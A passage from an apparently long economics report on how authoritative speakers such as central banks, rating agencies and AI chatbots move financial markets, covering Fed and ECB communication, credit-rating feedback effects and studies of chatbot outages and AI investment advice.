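| Five-year yield | +0.28 points | +0.37 points |
| Ten-year yield | +0.13 points | +0.28 points |
| S&P 500 share index | −4.3% | −1.0% |

Nine of the ten largest path surprises came with a written statement. Path surprises account for about three-quarters of the movement in five-year yields that the two kinds of surprise explain, and nine-tenths for ten-year yields. Shares responded much less, and their 1 percent fall could be due to chance. The response may have been weaker because a hint of higher rates also suggests a stronger economy, which is good for profits.

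Traders absorbed surprises about the current rate almost completely within half an hour, but took longer to absorb statements. Gürkaynak and colleagues suggest that traders need time to digest a text and are unsure how others will interpret it. If so, traders in one of the world's largest markets have a coordination motive, though the data can't show how much of the reaction it explains. The researchers also warn against treating statements as a separate tool. Investors respond to the Fed's words because they expect the Fed to act on them later.

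### Draghi's promise in 2012

In the summer of 2012, investors were selling Spanish and Italian government bonds. *Mario Draghi sends strong signal that ECB will act* (Milliken and Zaharia, 2012) described the market pressure on both countries as "frenzied". Some investors feared default, while others feared that a country would leave the euro and repay its debts in a new, weaker currency, which economists call redenomination risk.

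On 26 July 2012 Mario Draghi, president of the European Central Bank (ECB), told an investment conference in London that the bank was "ready to do whatever it takes to preserve the euro". He added, "believe me, it will be enough." DW's *ECB policy u-turn* (2013) pointed out that journalists often left out the first sentence's opening words, "Within our mandate". The qualification mattered because European law forbids the ECB to finance governments directly. Draghi went on to argue that high government borrowing costs fall within the mandate if they stop the bank's interest rate decisions from reaching the whole economy (Draghi, 2012, *Verbatim of the remarks at the Global Investment Conference*).

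Markets rose the same day, before any programme existed. The ECB announced on 2 August that it might buy bonds, and on 6 September it published the terms in *Technical features of Outright Monetary Transactions* (2012). The programme, known as OMT, allowed the bank to buy government bonds, mainly those with one to three years left to run, with no limit set in advance. A country first had to accept strict conditions under a European rescue programme. No country ever did, and the ECB never bought a bond under OMT. At the European Parliament's *Monetary Dialogue with Christine Lagarde* (2025), Lagarde, Draghi's successor, confirmed that the bank had still used neither OMT nor a similar instrument it created in 2022.

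Using high-frequency data, Altavilla, Giannone and Lenza (2016) found that the announcements lowered Italian and Spanish two-year yields by about 2 percentage points and left German and French ones unchanged. This suggests that investors had become less worried about Italy and Spain in particular, rather than expecting lower interest rates everywhere.

*ECB Policies Involving Government Bond Purchases* (Krishnamurthy, Nagel and Vissing-Jorgensen, 2017) compares OMT with an earlier programme under which the ECB actually bought bonds, holding €219.5 billion of them at the peak. Share prices across the European Union rose by about 4 percent on average in response to the earlier programme, and by about 13 percent in response to the three OMT announcements. A promise of unlimited purchases thus seems to have raised share prices more than large purchases did, although the two programmes came at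 different stages of the crisis.

The ECB said that OMT was mainly meant to remove redenomination risk. But when Krishnamurthy and colleagues broke down the fall in Italian, Spanish and Portuguese yields under both programmes, they attributed only 13 percent of it to that risk and 37 percent to lower default risk. They attributed the remaining half to reduced segmentation, in which some investors can't or won't hold a bond and its price depends on those who are left. The ECB may therefore have correctly expected its words to lower yields but misjudged how they would do so.

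### Two outcomes and the power to choose

*The "Mystery of the Printing Press" Monetary Policy and Self-fulfilling Debt Crises* (Corsetti and Dedola, 2014) explains how a promise to buy bonds can calm a market without any purchases. In a simplified version of the argument, a government has to borrow €100 billion for a year. It will repay up to €110 billion in full, but if it owes more, it will default and pay 80 percent of what it owes. Investors want to earn 3 percent.

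If investors expect full repayment, they charge 3 percent, the government owes €103 billion, and it repays. If they expect a default, they must charge 28.75 percent to make up for the loss. The government then owes almost €129 billion, defaults, and pays them €103 billion. Investors earn 3 percent in both cases, and whichever outcome they expected happens.

Only debts between about €85 billion and about €107 billion are vulnerable like this, because in that range the outcome depends on what investors expect other investors to do. Below it, the government could repay even at the panic rate, and above it, the government would default even at 3 percent.

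Now a central bank offers to buy €73 billion of the debt at 3 percent. If every other investor panics and charges 28.75 percent on the rest, the government owes just under €110 billion and can still repay. The other investors can work this out, so they have no reason to panic, and the bank doesn't have to buy anything. As in the full model, the offer doesn't have to cover the whole debt. But if the government had to borrow €120 billion, no amount of buying at 3 percent would prevent a default, which is one reason for attaching conditions to the offer.

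A central bank's offer to buy government bonds is credible because the bank can create money. People who hold that money risk inflation but not default, so the bank can borrow more cheaply than a government in trouble. Draghi's "it will be enough" came true partly because investors believed it, and they had good reason to, since the ECB could have bought the bonds. Milei's post about LIBRA had no such power behind it. A large speculator who attacks a currency backs his message with money, but he can run out of it.

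Nobody ever tested the promise, so nobody knows whether the ECB would have bought as many bonds as necessary. Its legal right to do so was also in dispute when the yields fell. The courts later upheld the programme, and Lagarde joked in 2019 that "if the lawyers are happy with it, we should all be happy", according to investingLive's *ECB president, Christine Lagarde, did not specifically touch on policy earlier*. An institution's reputation for being able to move a market can evidently affect prices for years without anyone seeing it use that power.

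### Do central banks reveal information?

A central bank's statement might also move prices because people think the bank knows more than they do. Evidence in *High Frequency Identification of Monetary Non-Neutrality* (Nakamura and Steinsson, 2013, revised 2018) seems to support this. When the Fed's announcements pushed interest rates up unexpectedly, professional forecasters raised their growth forecasts, even though higher rates normally slow the economy.

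Their explanation is that people take a rate rise as a sign that the Fed has seen good news about the economy. They built a model in which announcements change beliefs about the economy as well as about policy. They estimate that about two-thirds of the response of inflation-adjusted interest rates reflects changed beliefs about the rate a healthy economy needs, and the other third reflects tighter policy.

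*An Alternative Explanation for the "Fed Information Effect"* (Bauer and Swanson, 2023) argues that the Fed and forecasters react to the same public news. For example, forecasters might submit their growth forecasts on the 1st of the month, before a strong jobs report comes out on the 5th. On the 20th, the Fed responds to the report by raising rates more than traders expected. The forecasters also respond to the report, by raising their growth forecasts in the next month's survey. A researcher who compares the change in forecasts with the Fed's surprise will find that they move together, even if no forecaster learned anything from the Fed.

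The half-hour window doesn't solve this problem, because forecasts come monthly. Nakamura and Steinsson acknowledge that they need stronger assumptions for forecasts than for bond prices. Bauer and Swanson added the earlier public news to the regressions, asked the forecasters how they respond to the Fed, and examined market reactions to the announcements. They concluded in their working paper that there was "little if any role" for an information effect. Their case is stronger, particularly because they asked the forecasters directly, though it doesn't rule out that the Fed occasionally reveals something new.

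The answer affects how much a central bank could mislead people. If Nakamura and Steinsson are right, the Fed can make people more optimistic about the economy just by sounding optimistic. They note that hiding bad news might be the best policy when interest rates are at zero and the Fed can't cut them to offset the resulting pessimism. If Bauer and Swanson are right, the Fed's influence comes almost entirely from its control over interest rates, and a speaker without that control couldn't have the same influence.

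### The circularity problem

Central banks also try to learn from markets. Bond prices combine what thousands of traders know, so they might show signs of a recession before official statistics do. But the traders are also trying to guess what central banks will do.

*Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy* (Bernanke and Woodford, 1997) shows how forecasters' trust in a central bank can mislead it if it sets interest rates by their forecasts. Suppose a bank promises to adjust rates until forecasters predict inflation of 2 percent. Forecasters who see signs of a boom will still predict 2 percent if they trust the bank to offset it. The bank sees that forecast, learns nothing about the boom, and leaves rates alone. Inflation then rises because the bank relied on forecasts that assumed it would act.

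Morris and Shin (2018) similarly argue in *Central Bank Forward Guidance and the Signal Value of Market Prices* that the more traders rely on statements about future interest rates, the less prices reveal about what the traders themselves know. In their 2002 game, when public and private signals are equally precise, traders give their own information a weight of 0.50 if they have no motive to match one another's actions, but only 0.09 if that motive is strong (*r* = 0.9).

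A bank that knew these weights could subtract the effect of its statement and divide the remainder by 0.50 or 0.09. But this would also magnify any random movement in the price. A random movement of 0.1 points would look like news worth 0.2 points in the first case and 1.1 points in the second. A less careful bank might not subtract the effect of its statement at all. If it announced that the economy looked weak and bond yields fell, it would conclude that investors agreed, when they may only have been reacting to the announcement.

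A central bank can weaken this loop by saying less about its future decisions. In its July 2026 decision, the ECB said it was not "pre-committing to a particular rate path", which leaves traders to rely more on their own forecasts. The ECB also has evidence that doesn't come from traders, such as wage agreements and employment figures.

### Rating agencies

A credit rating is an opinion, usually a letter grade, on how likely a borrower is to repay. Three private companies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch, have long dominated the business. At *Rating the Raters*, a Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee hearing on the collapse of the energy company Enron, the opening statement described the agencies' power as "quasi-governmental".

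Much of the rating agencies' power came from governments. *An Examination of the Current Status of Rating Agencies* criticized American rules for using private ratings to decide which issuers of securities could skip some disclosure and registration requirements, even though nobody regulated the agencies. The law professor Partnoy called a good rating a "regulatory license", because borrowers were paying partly for the legal privileges that came with it. In 2010 the US Congress told regulators to remove ratings from their rules, but the practice survives elsewhere. According to *The use of the Eurosystem's monetary policy instruments*, by Weber, Carrera de Souza and Oosterhek, the ECB still uses private ratings when deciding which assets banks can offer as security for loans, and it added another agency, Scope Ratings, to its framework in 2024.

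These rules give doubters a strong reason to follow an opinion. A fund manager who thinks a downgrade is mistaken may still have to sell, because her fund can't hold bonds rated below investment grade (junk). An investor not bound by such a rule knows that these funds must sell, so he tries to sell first. He can check the funds' rules to see who must sell, whereas the LIBRA sceptic had to guess how many people would follow Milei.

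*Credit Ratings as Coordination Mechanisms* (Boot, Milbourn and Schmeits, 2006) describes a company that borrows money and then chooses between a safe project and a risky one. If investors expect the safe project, they lend at a low interest rate, and the safe project is then the owners' best choice. If investors expect the risky project, they charge a higher rate, and only the risky project can then leave the owners with a worthwhile profit. Both expectations are self-fulfilling, as in the government's case. If enough investors have to follow the rating, the others do best to follow it too, and the rating determines which outcome occurs. An agency can also warn that it is considering a downgrade, which gives the company a chance to fix the problem first.

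A rating can also bring about the default it predicts. *Feedback Effects of Credit Ratings* (Manso, 2013) studies companies whose interest payments rise when an agency downgrades them. For example, a company might pay €5 million a year in interest with an A rating, €7 million with a B and €9 million with a C. The agency gives an A only if the company has at least €2 million of earnings left after interest, and a B only if it has at least €1 million left.

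If the company earns €7 million, it has exactly €2 million left after interest and keeps its A. If it earns €6.9 million, it has €1.9 million left and drops to B. Its interest then rises to €7 million, which it can't fully cover, so it drops to C and owes €9 million. The company goes bankrupt because it earned €100,000 less, even though it could easily have paid its original interest. The agency's records will show a C-rated company that defaulted, which looks like a correct prediction.

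Manso concludes that agencies should consider both a rating's accuracy and its effect on the borrower's survival. He also finds that more competition between agencies can lead to more downgrades and defaults. Rivals therefore may not always make an influential speaker safer, although they do in Klumpp's model of competing traders.

Enron's collapse is hard to interpret for the same reason. The agencies rated its debt as investment grade until four days before it declared bankruptcy in December 2001. The downgrade came far too late as a warning, but it also helped cause the collapse, because it allowed some lenders to demand repayment. Enron had hidden huge debts, so it would probably have failed anyway.

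Rating agencies had made big mistakes before Enron. A statement at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing listed New York City's debt crisis in 1975, a default by a public power company in Washington State in 1983 and Orange County's bankruptcy in 1994. The *Written Statement of Raymond W. McDaniel* of Moody's conceded that rating agencies were among the watchdogs that had failed to spot or properly judge some companies' conduct. Yet ratings still moved prices. As long as rules required investors to use ratings, the agencies could lose some of their reputation for accuracy without losing much influence.

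### The Hannover Re allegations

An agency with that much influence could use it to win customers. According to NBC News' *Credit raters draw criticism*, Moody's began rating the German insurer Hannover Re without being asked, then published weaker grades over several years while seeking the company's business. Hannover refused to pay. In 2003 Moody's cut Hannover's debt to junk while other agencies still considered the company sound, and Hannover's shares lost about $175 million within hours.

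If Moody's lowered the grades to make Hannover pay, it was using the kind of leverage that lets a speaker profit from a threat. The sequence of events doesn't prove that Moody's did this. An agency that works without a company's help may grade cautiously because it has less information, and agencies can honestly disagree about an insurer's risks. McDaniel told US regulators that Moody's was committed to the best possible credit assessments, though this was a general statement and not a reply to Hannover's case.

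A better study would compare many companies that paid with similar ones that didn't, and check whether the grades of those that didn't pay were too low given how often they later defaulted. Whatever it found, a company deciding whether to pay would care mainly about how much the next downgrade might cost it. Other insurers could see from the $175 million loss how much damage a single agency could do.

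### What stands behind the words

These speakers differ in what backs their words and in who can hold them to account:

| | Central bank | Rating agency | Celebrity | AI adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Sets interest rates and creates money | Rules and contracts that refer to ratings | Fame, sometimes personal wealth | Many users who ask before acting |
| Mandate | Public, in law | Private, often with borrowers as paying customers | None | The developer's choice |
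| Rivals | None in its own currency | A few large agencies | Many | A few popular systems |
| Accountability | Parliament, courts, published records | Regulators, courts, a record of ratings | Mostly fraud law | The developer and general law |

Only a central bank can make its statements come true by spending money it creates. An AI adviser is closer to a celebrity in this respect, but it could gain the kind of power a rating agency has without giving better advice. If lenders or funds wrote contracts that required a sale whenever a particular system's risk score fell, even people who thought the score was worthless would have to watch it.

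Central banks account for their decisions by answering questions and criticism as well as by publishing them. ECB President Christine Lagarde answered questions from the European Parliament four times in 2025, and at the December session the committee's chair complained that the conditions for using the ECB's newer bond-buying instrument remained vague. In 2026 the ECB published a written response to Parliament's criticism that bond purchases distort prices. These exchanges can't force the bank to change its policy, but they create a public record that people can check its later statements against.

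### How central banks restrain themselves

Central banks limit when their officials speak. Fed policymakers stop commenting publicly on the economy and monetary policy from the second Saturday before a policy meeting until the Thursday after it. The ECB's quiet period starts a week before its meetings. Without these limits, an offhand remark just before a decision could move prices as if it were the decision.

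Central banks also publish accounts of their discussions, so that investors don't have to rely on private contacts. The Fed releases minutes three weeks after each meeting, sooner than it used to. The first minutes on this schedule, released on 4 January 2005, suggested more concern about inflation than traders had expected. Gürkaynak and colleagues report that five-year yields rose by 0.05 percentage points in half an hour, much as they would have after a policy statement with similar content. Publishing these accounts gives everyone the information at the same moment, but it also creates another occasion for moving the market.

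The third restraint applies to officials' trading with their own money. Someone who knew the Fed's new wording before its release on 28 January 2004 could have made more than $100,000 within half an hour by betting $10 million against five-year bonds. In September 2021 Robert Kaplan and Eric Rosengren, who led the Fed's regional banks in Dallas and Boston, announced that they were leaving after disclosures about their trading in 2020 drew public criticism. Rosengren cited ill health. The Fed's inspector general later found no violation of the trading laws or rules it examined, but said some of the trading created the appearance of a conflict of interest.

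The Fed's old rules had evidently allowed trading that damaged trust in it. In February 2022 the Fed banned senior officials from buying individual shares, holding individual bonds or cryptocurrencies, and betting on falling prices. They must now give 45 days' notice before most trades, obtain approval, and keep an investment for at least a year. The notice period makes it hard for officials to profit from a remark that moves bond prices for half an hour.

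## How far AI chatbots already shape trading

In recent surveys, more than half of small investors had asked an AI system about investments. During ChatGPT outages, small investors trade less, and their trades appear to be less similar. The best evidence on what they buy comes from a single American platform, where AI advice mostly improved their portfolios.

### How many investors ask a chatbot

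In July 2026 the polling firm Opinium surveyed 836 small investors in Britain, and 54 percent had used AI to look up investment information, according to Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026). *Generative AI and Retail Investment* (Baldinger, 2026) cites this survey and three others from the same year, with figures between 54 and 70 percent. *Generative AI and Investor Processing of Financial Information* (Blankespoor, Croom and Grant, 2024) reports an earlier survey of 2,175 investors, nearly half of whom already used AI. The share has probably grown since then, but the surveys asked different people different questions.

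Many of these users may have tried AI only once or twice. Researchers working with one of China's largest AI platforms analysed more than 1.7 million questions about shares, according to CUHK Business School's *How retail investors use GenAI to navigate stock markets*. They found that 40 percent of users asked just one such question and only 8.5 percent asked more than 20.

It is also getting easier to turn an AI's advice into a trade. On 25 August 2026 the German bank Scalable Capital began letting customers connect their investment accounts to outside AI assistants, as PYMNTS's *Retail Investing Opens Up to AI Assistants* reported. Among American brokers, Robinhood restricts the AI to a separate account, and Interactive Brokers allows it only to advise.

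### What happens when ChatGPT goes down

Comparing investors who use ChatGPT with those who don't is misleading, because keen traders may be more likely to try it. An outage avoids much of this problem. If a software fault unrelated to the stock market cuts everyone off, a change in trading over the next hour probably comes from losing ChatGPT. Economists call such an event a natural experiment, because it changes one thing for many people almost as randomly as a laboratory experiment would.

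Cheng, Lin and Zhao studied eight ChatGPT outages during American trading hours between February and August 2023. Chong reports in *Generative AI and the stock market* that trading volume fell by roughly 10 percent of its average level. The drop became pronounced only about 30 minutes after an outage began, which suggests that people were using ChatGPT for research rather than to place orders. The drop was larger for companies that had just released news, and larger among professional investors than among small ones.

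Another study found that soon after ChatGPT's release, the direction of small investors' trades began to match the mood that AI detected in financial texts, and that this match almost disappeared during outages (WashU Olin, *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors*, 2025).

*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) examines whether ChatGPT also makes small investors trade alike. The study covers 21 outages in 2023 and 2024 and 2,340 American stocks. It compares each five-minute interval of an outage with the same minutes on the five previous trading days. The data don't include traders' names, so the study identifies small investors' orders by the fractions of a cent that brokers typically add to or take off their prices.

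| | Change during outages |
|---|---|
| Small investors' trading volume | −5.6% |
| Number of their trades | −6.3% |
| Price movement that stocks across the market shared | from 17.0% to 11.4% |
| Price movement that stocks in an industry shared | from 20.8% to 14.1% |
| Volatility specific to one company | −12.1% |
| Volatility common to an industry | −20.6% |
| Volatility common to the whole market | −27.5% |

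Investors' opinions about each stock also diverged more during outages. He concludes that ChatGPT acts as a "belief homogenizer", which turns many small, separate mistakes into one large, shared one. Separate mistakes tend to cancel out across a portfolio, so an investor can protect herself from them by holding many stocks, but this doesn't work if the same mistake affects all the stocks.

The fall in trading is easier to believe than the fall in market-wide volatility. The study has 1.56 million observations, but each covers one stock in one five-minute interval, and anything else that happened to the market during an outage affected all the stocks at once. For market-wide volatility, the study in effect compares 21 outages with about 100 ordinary days.

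Some of the comparison days were unusual. The outage of 20 March 2023 makes up nearly a tenth of all the outage time, and He compares it with four days of the previous week, when investors were reacting to the failure of Silicon Valley Bank. Volatility might well have been lower on 20 March even if ChatGPT had been working. This one outage can't explain the whole result, but it shows how much a few unusual days could affect it.

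When each outage was dated one day earlier as a check, trading showed no significant fall, as expected if the real outages caused the effect. But in this check, the fall in the number of trades came very close to the weakest threshold for statistical significance that economists normally use, so part of the measured drop may have other causes. The measure of disagreement is also indirect. It relies on unusually heavy trading in a stock, which makes it harder to interpret when small investors were trading less.

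Even if the volatility figures are right, they don't show that shared movements explain most of the effect. Market-wide volatility fell most in percentage terms, but it was small to begin with. Company-specific volatility accounts for nearly half of the total fall across the three kinds of volatility, so ChatGPT would also have made individual stocks more volatile for reasons unrelated to the rest of the market.

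### Better informed or just more alike?

Cheng, Lin and Zhao reach a more favourable conclusion than He. In their abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Trading with ChatGPT*, they report that during outages individual trades moved prices less and returns varied less. They take this as a sign that fewer well-informed people were trading. They also find that trading with AI's help makes stock prices more informative in the long run.

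He found almost the same thing, with price impact down 15 percent and volatility down about 9 percent, but he explains it differently. Small investors often buy after a fall and sell after a rise, which makes it easier for others to trade. He argues that ChatGPT leads them to do this less and that they return to it during an outage.

Later price movements can help decide between these explanations, because a reversal suggests the trades carried little information. When small investors sold heavily with ChatGPT available, prices fell further for several minutes and then recovered over three to five days. The recovery was weaker after outages, which supports He's view, although most of these differences were only weakly significant.

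The figures for buying in He's study fit the favourable view better. When ChatGPT was available, prices tended to keep rising after heavy buying, with no sign of a reversal within five days. During outages, heavy buying predicted the next three days' returns significantly less well. He treats selling as the cleaner test, because people can usually sell only what they already own and so think harder about it. But the results for buying suggest that ChatGPT may have helped some small investors choose stocks.

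A shared source can make every user better informed and still make the crowd's average opinion worse. Suppose that 10,000 investors each estimate a share's value with a typical error of $10. If their errors are independent, they nearly cancel out, and the average estimate is typically wrong by only 10 cents. Now suppose that everyone consults the same chatbot, and each person's typical error falls to $5. This could combine a typical error of $3 from the chatbot, shared by everyone, with one of $4 that is each person's own, since independent errors add as squares (9 + 16 = 25). The personal errors still nearly cancel out in the average, but the chatbot's error doesn't, so the average estimate is now typically wrong by about $3, thirty times as much as before.

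In a real market, professional traders with other sources would correct some of that $3 error. How much remains depends on how many people use the same source. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* presents a model in which AI use makes prices more accurate at first, then less accurate as more people use AI and their errors become correlated.

The studies also cover different investors. Cheng, Lin and Zhao found the strongest effects among institutions, which have other information to check an answer against, while He looked only at small investors' orders. In their study of the Chinese platform, *How Stock Market Participants Use Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Ecker, Li and colleagues (2026) found that heavier AI use went with more informed trading and higher trading costs. The two often go together because dealers charge more when they suspect that the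 other side knows more than they do, so higher trading costs don't prove that investors are making shared mistakes.

AI's effect on trading also seems to depend on where people use it. Hirshleifer, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Opinion Ecosystems, and Finance*, compared posts that AI had probably written on two investment sites. On Seeking Alpha, where editors review every article, very positive AI articles preceded a gain of 0.35 percent over the next week, with no later reversal. On the Reddit forum WallStreetBets, which has no such review, AI posts tended to appear after small investors had been buying heavily, and unusually heavy trading and higher volatility followed. The posts may have added to the excitement or only been part of it.

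### What an outage can't reveal

We can learn from an outage what changes when people lose ChatGPT for an hour or two, but little about the effect of advice they have already taken. Someone ChatGPT persuaded a week earlier to sell her bank shares can still sell them during the outage, and a slow shift from single stocks to funds wouldn't show up in such a short period at all.

He's data contain no conversations or individual accounts, so nobody can check whether the people who stopped trading were using ChatGPT, or what it had told them. Some users probably switched to Claude or Gemini, in which case the true effect of AI is larger than the estimates. Others may have waited and traded later. An outage also interrupts the work of journalists and analysts, so small investors may trade less partly because they have less to read.

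Lu, Xu and Vulicevic (2026) address some of these problems by studying outages at ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini between March 2023 and November 2025. As LeCompte describes in *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?*, they separate failures at one provider from failures at several, which leave users with fewer substitutes. They also focus on outages that coincide with company news and last beyond the close of trading, to test whether prices adjust to news more slowly when AI is unavailable.

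A study that He cites examined a longer interruption, Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023, and its results differed from He's. Investors' holdings then became more correlated with one another and their portfolios more volatile. Losing ChatGPT apparently left these investors less diversified.

### Conversations linked to portfolios

Baldinger's study fills the largest gap in the outage research by connecting what an AI adviser told people with what they then bought. It uses data from Mezzi, an American wealth management platform that introduced an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini in November 2024. Gupta, who supervised the research, reports in *Your Portfolio on AI* (2026) that it covers 70,000 pairs of questions and answers, along with users' trades and holdings in all their linked accounts.

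Investors started using the assistant at different times, so Baldinger could compare changes in new users' purchases with changes among people who had not yet started. Adoption increased investment in index funds relative to individual stocks by 7.6 percentage points. Gupta puts this at about 23 percent of the earlier level, which implies a rise from roughly 33 to 41 percent of new purchases. The change appeared in the first month and lasted at least nine months.

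The shift made portfolios more efficient. Baldinger estimates how much expected return investors give up, at the risk they take, by diversifying too little. This loss fell by an average of 0.43 percentage points, or $430 a year on a $100,000 portfolio, and by 1.01 points for the least diversified investors. These are expected gains, not profits already made.

Within ten trading days, users acted on 36 percent of the answers that recommended a purchase, though some would have bought the same thing anyway. A change that users didn't choose provides better evidence. In December 2025, Mezzi rewrote the hidden instructions that the AI receives with every question to encourage it to name specific investments. The share of answers that explicitly recommended buying rose from 18 to 33 percent, then fell to 6 percent after Mezzi reversed the change in January. Funds' share of purchases rose by 8 percentage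 points, then fell by the same amount.

Many people rearrange their investments around the new year, so the instructions may not fully explain the rise and fall. But together, the two changes are strong evidence that the advice changed what people bought. They also show that whoever writes an AI adviser's instructions can influence many investors' trades without persuading any of them directly.

A controlled experiment can measure this kind of influence more precisely. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) describes an experiment that randomly gave participants one of two AI recommendations for a pension portfolio. If one group were advised to hold 40 percent in shares and the other 80 percent, and they ended up with 50 and 70 percent on average, a 40-point difference in advice would have produced a 20-point difference in choices, or half as much. This measure excludes what people would have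 done anyway.

Shared advice can be good advice. Gupta reports that one fund, VTI, received 54 percent of the assistant's recommendations. A million people who bought VTI on the same advice would be trading much alike, but most of them would be better diversified, because the fund holds almost the whole American stock market. Their money would also be spread across thousands of companies, so it would do little to drive up the price of any one. Gupta still worries that models recommend the same few investments to nearly everyone, because a mistake about one of those investments would reach all of the models' users.

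Mezzi's customers may not be typical, because they had signed up for help with their finances and linked their accounts. The assistant could see each customer's portfolio, and customers were more likely to follow answers that discussed it in detail. A chatbot that knows nothing about a user's holdings may be less persuasive.

### What chatbots tend to recommend

The quality of the advice depends partly on what the chatbot is asked. Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues, in *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*, asked 32 models to build portfolios for 64 imaginary investors. They found the portfolios generally suitable, although some favoured the investor's home country, and past returns matched those of professionally managed portfolios. But Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (2026), in *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, collected daily stock recommendations from several models and found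 that the resulting portfolios were undiversified and did not earn significant abnormal returns. The models favoured large companies whose share prices had been rising, and chose them mainly by how much media attention they received.

A chatbot may suggest an index fund to someone who asks how to invest her savings, but famous companies whose shares have already risen to someone who asks which stocks to buy. Many AI companies have been like that in recent years, so a chatbot could recommend them often even if it had no special preference for its own industry.

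Chatbots also tend to predict that recent price moves will continue. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, asked GPT-4o to rank ten stocks by their returns over the next week in each of 1,283 contests. They gave the model twelve weeks of past returns without company names, and it put too much weight on the latest ones. Returns in the data tended to reverse, so its rankings were slightly worse than chance. The most effective of several changes to the instructions reduced the bias by only about 30 percent.

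Models from competing companies made similar mistakes. When Chen and colleagues asked for forecasts of the whole American market, GPT-4o's forecasts had a correlation of 0.74 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and 0.67 with Gemini 2.5 Pro's, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Newer models may do better, but the result suggests that asking a second chatbot is a weaker check than it seems.

Li and Yu (2025), in *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models*, found an even more uniform view of sustainability. They gave ten models surveys that earlier researchers had used with investors, about companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) records. Small investors in the United States had expected ESG portfolios to return 5.2 percent a year and the market 7.1 percent. The models expected 6.6 and 6.8 percent. The models' forecasts typically differed from their average by less than 1 percentage point, compared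 with 4 to 5 points for the investors' forecasts.

Part of that uniformity comes from the method. Li and Yu told each model to play a particular kind of investor and used settings that reduce random variation in its answers, whereas real users ask in their own words. In *The double-edged mind*, Damm, Bauer and colleagues (2026) found that users can get even an unbiased chatbot to confirm what they already want to believe. If many people do so, chatbots may reinforce users' disagreements as well as their shared mistakes.

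The models' leanings may still be reaching the market through professionals. Li and Yu examined more than 36,000 reports by stock analysts from 2023 and 2024, using software to detect AI-written text. After analysts began using AI, they became more positive about companies with high ESG scores, but not about companies in general. This is consistent with the models' leanings, though analysts who took up AI early may have been changing their minds for other reasons.

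### Do the models follow a crowd?

Herding means giving one's own information little weight and acting alike, either because of others' actions or because of a shared source. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) tested whether AI models herd because of others' actions. They repeated an experiment in which 32 financial professionals traded an asset of unknown value. Each trader received a private clue and could see what earlier traders had done.

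Four AI models played the game in the professionals' place. Depending on the version, they followed their private clues in 61 to 97 percent of decisions, compared with 46 to 51 percent for the professionals. The models ignored their private clues because of earlier trades in 0 to 9 percent of decisions, compared with about 20 percent for people. When they did, they usually traded against the crowd.

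The models were not better at every kind of reasoning. They gave too little weight to other people's trades, which often contain useful information, and this sometimes cost them money. They also got confused when red stood for good news and green for bad. Hansen and Lee still suggest that wider use of AI advice could mean fewer bubbles.

Hu and Zhao (2026), in *Fin-Bias*, found that models were much less independent when the text they read included someone else's opinion. They gave models 8,868 analyst reports, each of which opened with a rating of bullish, neutral or bearish, and asked for the models' own ratings. They left the analyst's rating in, removed it, or replaced it with a false one. GPT-5 agreed with the analyst 87.4 percent of the time without seeing the rating and 94.6 percent of the time after seeing it, so that one sentence cut its disagreements by more than half. Models also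 tended to adopt false ratings that contradicted the rest of the report.

Copying the analysts didn't help the models predict returns. When the models were shown the real ratings, they were right about 33 percent of the time, roughly as often as the analysts. Because Hu and Zhao classed 40 percent of the outcomes as neutral, a model that always answered "neutral" would have done better.

The two experiments are compatible, because following other traders differs from believing a written opinion. The models in Hansen and Lee's game could compare a list of trades with their own clue, while those in Hu and Zhao's test read an opinion at the start of a report that mostly supported it. Hu and Zhao's test is probably closer to everyday use, because investors usually ask chatbots about news and commentary. Chatbots could therefore repeat a prominent online opinion to many investors, who might not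 know where it came from.

Independent models wouldn't prevent herding among their users either. A chatbot could ignore every other trader, reach its own conclusion about a stock, and give that conclusion to a million people. Hansen and Lee say they didn't study this.

### Following the advice or following the crowd

If 10,000 people ask ChatGPT about a stock, get similar answers and believe them, they will trade alike even if each thinks that nobody else has asked. This is the kind of herding He describes, and it can happen even if ChatGPT has no reputation for moving markets. The sceptic who bought LIBRA, by contrast, was counting on other people to buy it too.

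Trust in the advice explains Baldinger's results much better than a coordination motive does. The assistant's users mostly moved into index funds, and the effect on their portfolios lasted for months. Someone planning to resell quickly to other chatbot users would have little reason to buy a fund that holds the whole stock market. The results in He's paper are harder to interpret, because either motive can produce a price move that reverses.

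Researchers studying the Chinese platform found that stocks tended to rise on days when the AI's answers about them were positive, especially if users rated the answers as helpful. One of the researchers, Wu Fan, thinks that the AI mostly reflects existing market sentiment, though users who trust it might then push the price up further. Questions also surged after companies made headlines, so the news could have caused the trades, the questions and the positive answers.

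None of these studies measured whether investors expected other people to get the same advice and act on it. One extra question in the surveys could measure this. Users have less reason to expect others to act on the same advice when it is personalised, because other people may be getting different answers.

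## Private advice, public statements and public opinion

A celebrity's followers can see that a post has thousands of other readers, while a chatbot's users see only their own answers. Private advice may persuade people as well as a public statement does, but it gives them less reason to expect that others will act on it. Someone who doubts the advice needs that expectation before she will act on it herself.

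### Why one message can work better than ten

The economist Ariel Rubinstein's email game (1989) shows how hard it can be to coordinate through private messages. Morris and Shin (1996), in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, describe it with two generals, but it works equally well with two investors, Anna and Ben, who can each buy a stake in a company. If the company is sound and both buy, each gains $1 million. Otherwise, anyone who buys loses $2 million. Each should therefore buy only if success is more than two-thirds likely.

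Only Anna can find out whether the company is sound. If it is, her computer emails Ben's, and each computer automatically confirms every email it receives, including confirmations. Each email has a 1 percent chance of getting lost, and the exchange stops when one does.

If Ben gets no email, he concludes the company is probably unsound and doesn't buy. If Anna has sent the first email but received no confirmation, either her email or Ben's confirmation got lost. The first is slightly more likely (50.3 percent), because Ben could only confirm an email that arrived. Ben has probably heard nothing, so Anna stays out too. If Ben has received her email but no reply to his confirmation, he thinks his confirmation probably got lost, in which case Anna is staying out, so he stays out too. The same reasoning applies to every later email. After ten have arrived, both investors know the company is sound,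 and each knows that the other knows, but neither buys.

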